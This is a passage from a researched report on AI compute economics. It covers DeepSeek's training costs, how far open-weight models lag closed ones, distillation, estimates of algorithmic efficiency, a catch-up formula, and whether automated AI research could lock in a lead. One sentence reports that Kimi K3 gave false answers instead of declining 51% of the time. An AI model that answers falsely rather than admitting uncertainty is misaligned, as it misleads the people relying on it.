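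The sample has other limits. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard on which 770 entries share 211 base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 809 independent training runs. Mertens and colleagues checked their results on a second benchmark, a set of hard math problems, and compute still accounted for about three-quarters of performance at the frontier. But they left out reasoning models, which were the frontier by early 2025. GPT-4.5, the best model in their data, scored five points lower on the ECI than o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The study therefore describes how developers reached the frontier before reasoning models changed what they could get from a given training run.

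## What developers with smaller budgets achieved

Developers with a small fraction of the leaders' compute have kept matching the leaders' capabilities about three to seven months later. By September 2026, none had ranked first on a general index of model quality. Most are Chinese companies that publish their models' parameters, so outsiders know much more about their methods and costs than about those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

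### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3. DeepSeek-AI (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, described it as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave its training cost as $5.576 million. This was the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent:

$$2{,}788{,}000 \text{ chip-hours} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips for about two months. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. Pre-training took 96% of the GPU hours, while post-training took only 5,000 hours and cost $10,000.

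DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the hardware. If DeepSeek's 50,000 Hopper chips were worth about $1 billion, as reported, then the 2,048 in this cluster cost around $41 million, not counting networking and buildings. The developers that Denain and Wu studied spent 9.6% to 22.6% of their research compute budgets on final runs. At those shares, DeepSeek's research compute would have cost about $25–58 million in total.

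The figure is believable for the training run itself. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated from the model's design that training should take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported, and concluded that V3 still followed the known scaling laws. The run nonetheless used very little compute by the standards of the time. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and performed no better.

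DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, followed in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a first version for about 198 hours and the final one for about 80 hours, both on 512 H800 chips, plus 5,000 chip-hours for preparing data. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at the same rental price. But DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, so this cost is on top of V3's. It also excludes trials on a smaller model.

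### How V3 saved compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The router gives each expert $i$ a score $s_i$ for how well it suits the token, picks the experts with the highest scores, and weights their outputs by

$$g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{chosen}} s_j}$$

This is why V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the usual approximation gives

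$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute. It would probably also have produced a better model, so the saving at equal quality is smaller.

Routers can send too much work to a few experts, which leaves some chips overloaded and others idle. Developers usually prevent this by penalizing uneven routing during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how heavily their outputs are weighted.

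DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process and take up less memory than the usual 16-bit ones. Its engineers scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating, which reduced the delays caused by the H800's slow links. Another technique, multi-head latent attention, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. A language model normally stores a large amount of data about every earlier token in a conversation, and V3 compresses this data.

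Methods like these don't necessarily take much compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cataloged 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100s. DeepSeek itself had developed five of the 17 used in V3. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so the actual compute use, including failed attempts, was higher. The compute used for new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none.

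### How V3 and R1 compared with the best models

Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 on the ECI, between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.4, so DeepSeek's comparison with those two models was fair. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released the same month as V3, scored 142.8.

DeepSeek released R1 to compete with OpenAI's o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, notes that Llama 3.1 405B took over a year to match GPT-4. R1 arrived only four months after o1-preview, the first public version of o1, though it didn't fully catch up. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 142.2 on the ECI, almost level with o1, but by then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 147.3.

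Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, including V3, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. R1 became famous, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work. It argues that this changed in mid-2026, because GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

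### Open-weight models in 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points on its index of model quality. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the electronics company Xiaomi, each scored 54. The best closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 60.

Kimi K3 came closer in July, scoring 57, three points behind Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that it cost about a third as much per task. According to The Information, it also came first on a coding leaderboard from Arena, a company that ranks AI models. But Artificial Analysis reported that when K3 couldn't answer a question correctly, it gave a false answer rather than declining to answer 51% of the time, up from 39% for K2.6.

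Artificial Analysis then replaced some of its tests. These are the scores on version 4.3 of the index in early September, which The Code, a newsletter, reproduced in part:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | closed | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | closed | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | closed | 50 |
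| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | closed | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | closed | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | open | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | open | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | DeepSeek | open | 36 |

Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 on the old version and six behind on the new one. The change shows how much a model's apparent distance from the frontier can depend on the choice of tests, though neither gap is more correct.

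By mid-November, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5.0.1, which is harder. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, has these scores:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
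| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |

GLM-5.3 appears in both tables. In September it was nine points behind the leaders, and two months later it still scored higher than the newest models from Xiaomi and the French company Mistral. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far ahead of the other open-weight models and uses the most parameters per token. But parameters per token don't explain the rest of the ranking, since DeepSeek's model uses the fewest and came second.

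The training runs behind earlier open-weight models were tiny compared with the largest closed ones. These are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
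| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – |

Training DeepSeek's V4 Pro took less than half the compute that GPT-4 took in 2023. The final training run would have cost about $16 million at V3's cost per operation. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one-eightieth of the compute, but it came out six and a half months later.

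Moonshot's newer models are much larger. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimates that K3 uses 50 billion parameters per token, about half the number Artificial Analysis lists for K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot trained a model in this size range on 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as V3 was trained on, the run would take between $9 \times 10^{24}$ and $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Even the higher figure is about what GPT-4 took.

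### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, between January 2023 and October 2025. From January to May 2026 the average was four months and 8 points.

The ECI comes from a statistical model that estimates a capability $C_m$ for each AI model and a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, the predicted score is

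$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\alpha_b$ controls how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI then calculates a lag for every day in the period. It takes the best open-weight model available on that day and finds the most recent date on which the best model overall wasn't significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the ECI many times with random samples of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the samples.

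This test is generous. Requiring the open-weight model's actual estimate to be higher raises the average lag for 2026 to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the previous November. By the stricter test, it was five months behind at release, and the lag grew daily until a better open-weight model came out.

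Another method measures only the lag on release day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) points out that these backward-looking lags don't measure how long a follower will need to reach today's frontier, which could be longer than the measured lag if the leaders speed up.

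The true gap may be larger than these figures. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more for public ones, and that closed labs sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. Private tests may somewhat overstate the gap, though, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which don't always run open-weight models well.

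Lags on specific skills are mostly longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months in cyber skills for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and about 7 months in visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4–7 months behind in cyber skills, compared with 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

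According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios contrasted this with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later. But K3's results on general benchmarks don't refute his claim about cyber skills, and the AISI and Epoch AI estimates overlap with the lower end of his range.

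### How much of the catching up was distillation?

Strictly, distillation means training a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next token. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities for a closed model, so they train on its answers instead.

Epoch AI reports that developers can distill R1 with around 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%.

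Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens this way. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this amount of data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but not replace reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI has only weak evidence for its guess that distillation cuts the necessary compute several-fold. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other methods, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

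Sequoia Capital argues that distillation mainly shortens the expensive process of turning a strong base model into a near-frontier one, and that it doesn't fully explain China's lead in open-weight models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that Kimi K3 was the first real sign that Chinese labs might simply be very good at developing models.

K3's first place in coding supports him, because a model that only imitated Claude and GPT would be unlikely to beat both of them. The leaderboard covers only one kind of task, though, and a distilled model can surpass its teacher after further training. V3's low training cost is clearer evidence of original work, since copying another model's answers doesn't make each training step cheaper. Other labs have also built on DeepSeek's published methods. *GLM-5 Scales Up* notes that Zhipu AI's GLM-5 uses a DeepSeek technique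 for handling long texts with less computation.

Distillation probably helps these developers stay only months behind. Nobody has measured how much it helps, and the effect could vary considerably between models.

### Did open models fall behind, as Aschenbrenner expected?

Aschenbrenner's forecast that secret methods would put a few American labs far ahead of everyone else, including developers of open-weight models, has not come true so far. Even a lag of eight months would be shorter than the year or more that open models needed to match GPT-4. The increase in the average lag from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the second average covers only five months and a handful of releases.

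A narrower version of the forecast has held up, since the best general models are still closed. But Aschenbrenner's case for keeping lab secrets from rivals depended on the broader version. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard that graded this forecast as wrong argues that a lead of a few months only delays rivals. It adds that distillation, if it works, is further evidence against a lasting advantage because it lets rivals copy the leaders' abilities cheaply.

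The scorecard would reopen the question if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of frontier models in a row, or if open models turned out to depend heavily on distillation and the leaders found a lasting way to block it. The second condition is important because Aschenbrenner's forecast assumed that labs would protect what they had, and labs that sell access to their models to almost anyone haven't fully done that.

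Kokotajlo's expectation that small outfits would struggle to compete is harder to judge. Moonshot stays near the frontier with far less compute than OpenAI, but a company that can train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters isn't small in the ordinary sense. If it relies on distillation, it also depends on models trained in the giant data centers.

### Enough to lead, or only enough to follow?

DeepSeek's progress in 2025 is the best evidence that a small budget is enough. Its best model gained 13 ECI points with only about a quarter more training compute, while OpenAI's gained 11. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the leaders' advantage was shrinking because so much progress now comes from improving a model after its release. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

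Much of the gain in DeepSeek's R1 came from reasoning, which OpenAI had introduced first with o1-preview. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 half a year later. This is consistent with followers saving money by learning from leaders which methods work. Followers still have to do a lot of their own research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, spent most of their research compute on things other than final training runs.

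Developers trailing the leaders don't seem to think they have enough compute. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem had never been money but the bans on shipping advanced chips. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

Developers with small budgets have so far been able to follow the leaders closely, but there is little sign that they can overtake them. That could change if a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute found the next method as important as reasoning. It would then have to stay ahead while much richer rivals copied the method, which would be especially hard if it published the model.

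## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls, and how long a compute lead lasts

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should need roughly 5 to 11 months to reach the leader's current capability, provided its own compute grows about fourfold a year. The range is wide because nobody knows how fast the training compute needed for a fixed capability is falling. Published estimates for language models range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year.

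### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The oldest estimate is for image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the system that started the deep-learning boom, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. It also observed that gains from better methods and better hardware multiply. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If better methods also cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the dollar cost falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year, close to Amodei's rough figure of four.

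That threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It implies a total gain of about 22,000 times. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it misses most of what developers have since gained from teaching models to reason. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the estimate, calls this assumption clearly false and gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

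*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at a factor of six by relating each model's capability score $C_m$ to its training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much a model improves with more compute, and $b$ measures the quality of its methods and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta b / k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

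The weak point is $k$, because measuring it requires models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough public data. The first two families give rates of 5 and 4 times a year, and the third gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate and uses a more direct method. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it finds the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. Across the scores, the training compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgment, was almost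 60.

Estimates based on single scores put the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a score at anywhere from 2 to 30,000 times. Such extremes arise when the first model to reach a score is inefficient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 within about a week with a tenth of the compute, but training had not become ten times as efficient in that week. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute, which works out at $5^{12}$, or about 240 million times a year.

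Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", argued that MIRI's result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. MIRI removed both models and still got an average of 44 and a median of 16, and Shah accepted that he had been wrong about this. He still thought the estimate was too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and because reasoning models get some of their ability from extra compute used to answer questions, which the training figures leave out. But he agreed that three was too low for a developer that is catching up.

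MIRI and Shah made more similar forecasts than their argument would lead a reader to expect. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, scored about 66 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. MIRI predicted that within a year some model trained with about a twentieth of that compute would score 65, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so the forecasts are now hard to grade.

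Epoch AI's best guess is that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This figure covers all training, but developers publish so little about post-training that the estimate relies largely on judgment.

### Catching up is easier than leading

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how quickly anyone can repeat what a leader has done. The lower estimates are meant to measure how fast the best models would improve if training compute stayed the same. Catch-up should be faster, because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can copy some of the leader's methods or train on the outputs of the leader's models.

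Distillation can help followers catch up with much less compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, so distillation wouldn't have helped its developer reach that level. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" leaves out models identified as distilled. MIRI keeps them in because real followers can use distillation. Keeping them in is the better choice for estimating how long a lead lasts.

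Better training data probably explains much of the fall as well. If efficiency rose by a factor of 10 a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and Epoch AI doubts that differences in design could account for that. Developers have moved from messy web text to carefully filtered data and examples written by other models, often aimed at the skills they want. A rival can't copy a private dataset by reading a paper about the model, but it can recover some of the benefit through distillation.

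### Why prices fall at different rates

The price of using a model also falls quickly, and the rate again depends on the unit. MIRI cites Epoch AI's figures for the price per token, which fell by factors of 9, 40 and 900 a year at three different levels of capability. OpenAI has called a factor of 40 a year a reasonable estimate.

The actual savings are smaller than these figures because newer models often use more tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model cost about the same per token but wrote much longer answers, so it was more expensive to use.

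Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Price of Progress* by measuring the cost of running whole benchmarks. They found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for the part of the decline that came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed a factor of about 3 to more efficient methods.

| Source | What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Range |
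|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training to a fixed level | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a fixed level, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training to a fixed level | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | The cheapest training run that reaches a fixed level | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model to get a fixed benchmark score | 5–10× | – |
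| Epoch AI, cited by MIRI | A token from a model at a fixed level | 9×, 40× or 900× | – |

Customers pay for finished work, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score is closer to what matters to them than the price of a token. Neither price measures what a rival would have to spend to train a similar model. The cost of running the best models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were getting bigger and reasoning for longer. The newest capabilities can therefore get more expensive even as the price of older ones falls close to zero.

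### The catch-up formula

A follower that keeps getting more chips catches up sooner than one with a fixed budget. Suppose a leader first reaches some level with compute $C$, when a follower has only $C/R$. The compute needed for that level falls by a factor of $a$ each year, so after $t$ years it is $C/a^t$. The follower's compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, to $(C/R)g^t$. The follower catches up when the two are equal:

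$$\frac{C}{R}\,g^t = \frac{C}{a^t}$$

This gives

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln(ag)}$$

A growth rate of $g = 4$ is roughly the industry's actual rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs have grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. The table uses $g = 4$ except in the last column, where the follower's compute doesn't grow.

| Yearly fall in compute needed ($a$) | 3× lead | 10× lead | 100× lead | 10× lead, no growth |
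|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 months | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| 3× | 5 months | 11 months | 22 months | 25 months |
| 6× | 4 months | 9 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 10× | 4 months | 7 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 16× | 3 months | 7 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 60× | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months | 7 months |

If $a$ is 3, even a leader with 100 times a rival's compute is less than two years ahead.

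The delay depends much more on $a$ when the follower can't get more chips. Raising $a$ from 3 to 60 cuts that follower's delay from 25 months to 7, but only roughly halves the delay for a follower that keeps getting more chips. DeepSeek is somewhere in between. The compute for its training runs grew by about 2.2 times a year from V3 in December 2024 to V4 Pro in April 2026. At that rate, with $a$ at 3, DeepSeek would take a little under 15 months to make up for a tenfold lead.

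Open-weight developers have caught up faster than this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index about eight months after GPT-5 came out. If K2.6 took about as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, the compute needed to reach that score fell by a factor of 11 in that time, or a factor of 30 to 40 a year. That rate is within MIRI's range and far above the threefold estimate. But this is a single case, and Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5's training compute is speculative.

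The formula also leaves out the months a follower spends working out the leader's methods and training. With a threefold lead, these delays could easily matter more than the difference in compute.

### Why the leader stays ahead

By the time a follower reaches the leader's old level, the leader has usually advanced further. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability as its cost falls, and a performance effect, which lets each developer get more capability from the same budget. The access effect helps the follower, but the performance effect helps the leader too. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but a developer that still had $1,000 to spend could train a better classifier.

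The formula can include the leader's growth. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of $G$ a year, then the level it reaches $T$ years from now will take the follower a further

$$t = \frac{\ln R + T\ln(G/g)}{\ln(ag)}$$

years to match. If both grow at the same rate, $G/g$ is 1 and the follower stays the same number of months behind forever. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's grows 2.2-fold, with $a$ at 3, the delay gets about five months longer every year.

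The gap between open and closed models hasn't grown nearly that fast, most likely because followers gain more from efficiency than leaders do, especially through distillation, and because leaders have used much of their extra compute for things other than larger training runs.

Even a small lead could be very valuable. In a contest like stock trading or a lawsuit, a model may only have to be slightly better than the opponent's. A company can also use a temporary lead to attract customers who then find it inconvenient to switch. AGI might help its developer in both ways, even if rivals could build it too a few months later.

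Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits equally from new methods, then drop the assumption. Leading developers employ many of the best researchers and publish less than they used to, and some design their own chips. If leading developers keep their methods secret, $a$ will be smaller for followers than for leaders, and a lead will last longer than the table shows.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

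A method can also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training small language models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removing modern improvements from them. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient at the smallest scale. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

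The advantage of the transformer grew with scale. According to Epoch AI's summary of the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extrapolated to the typical large run of 2023, the total gain from all the improvements since 2012 is about 3,360 times:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

Switching to the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, a better balance between model size and data for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. A developer with little compute would therefore have benefited much less from the same discoveries.

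This is good evidence that some methods work better at scale, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiments used less than $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 depends on extrapolating across four or more orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The experiments also didn't test better data or reasoning training, which have mattered more since 2023.

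Scale-dependent methods can help a follower catch up with a leader. In these experiments, a follower using a transformer could have matched an LSTM trained with $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP with about 1/26 of the compute, compared with about 1/6 at $10^{15}$ FLOP. The transformer therefore makes up for a larger compute lead at the higher level. But if the leader also adopts the transformer, it gains even more than the follower and moves further ahead.

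Developers may also need a lot of compute to find such methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team that reviewed the literature, ran small experiments, and concluded that the biggest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

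Eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations in Barnett's survey. This seems to show the opposite, but the survey gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer, and the compute that new innovations need is growing. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which would exclude most universities but not DeepSeek or Moonshot.

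### Could automated research make a short lead permanent?

People who expect compute to decide the race can accept all of this and reply that a lead has to last only until AI takes over AI research. As in the AI 2027 scenario, the leader could then use its extra chips to run automated researchers that improve its methods faster than rivals can improve theirs.

Suppose the leader has three times a rival's compute, which normally puts it about five months ahead. Its automated researchers then improve its methods at a rate of 100-fold a year for six months, while the rival's methods improve at threefold a year. The leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 3 times to about 17 times, and the rival is now almost 14 months behind. If the rival steals or rediscovers the new methods, the advantage falls back to 3 times, so the reply depends on the leader keeping its methods secret as well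 as improving them quickly.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that if research could speed up that much without more chips, limits on hardware wouldn't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. The usual objection is that each improvement takes more research than the last, so extra researchers may only keep progress from slowing down.

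*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates which effect is stronger. In the model, the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed, and progress keeps accelerating only if AI improves fast enough in two ways. It has to be able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the humans who do the rest will hold up the work. It also has to do more work per chip, since the same chips would otherwise have to cover more and more tasks.

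Each condition has a rate of return, which has to be above 1. For efficiency, it is

$$r_E = \frac{\text{growth in efficiency}}{\text{growth in research input}} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

Both growth rates are yearly and logarithmic, so efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. A return of 1.07 means that each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

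The return for the share of tasks is higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. If task lengths in real research are spread similarly, each doubling of the length AI can complete lets it take over about 60% of the remaining human work. METR's tasks are a questionable stand-in for research, which also involves choosing problems and judging results that have no answer key.

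Both returns are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for the share of tasks. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, which is a clearer result. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

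So the disagreement over whether efficiency improves 3-fold or 60-fold a year matters here too. Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold would raise the efficiency return to about 2.7. That estimate would be generous because Tadepalli's model depends on the cost of running finished models. Epoch AI's figure is for training, and may include gains from distillation that a leader can't use.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that automated researchers would need for experiments and for training new models. This matters for the race because having more chips would help most with that work. Epoch AI thinks that many past efficiency gains came from using a few good methods at ever larger scale. If so, research would slow down if training runs stopped growing. Its author leans against an explosion for this reason, but gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of progress in a single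 year. Better data might avoid the bottleneck if AI could produce it without much larger training runs.

If compute is the bottleneck in AI research, automating that research would still favor the developer with the most chips, but would be less likely to make a lead of a few months permanent. If it isn't, a small lead could become decisive, and the winner might be whoever automated research first.

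There isn't yet good public data on how strong the feedback is. AI companies reported in 2026 that AI was speeding up their research, but Tadepalli notes that each company uses different statistics. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only the totals.

Benchmark scores might reveal a large acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with realistic noise, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed. In the real data, it found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. METR's measurements of task length suggest a similar speedup in 2024.

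## What governments did, and how far compute separated the United States from China

By late November 2026, neither the United States nor China had taken over the development of AGI. Private companies paid for the largest American clusters, and the labs that used them were still rivals. The United States had roughly 7 to 13 times as much AI compute as China, but the best Chinese models were probably about four to eight months behind.

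### What Washington did, and who paid

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true. So far, the US government has made it easier for companies to build data centers and has left them to pay for the construction. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, but companies and investors provided the money. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the government's own contributions: permitting reforms to speed up data centers and their power supply, fewer rules for AI companies, and an AI Action Plan in July 2025 that made energy and infrastructure priorities.

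JPMorganChase cites an estimate that US firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. That is about 1.6% of US GDP, or four times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Aschenbrenner was right that American industry would mobilize on this scale, but he expected Congress to pay for much of it.

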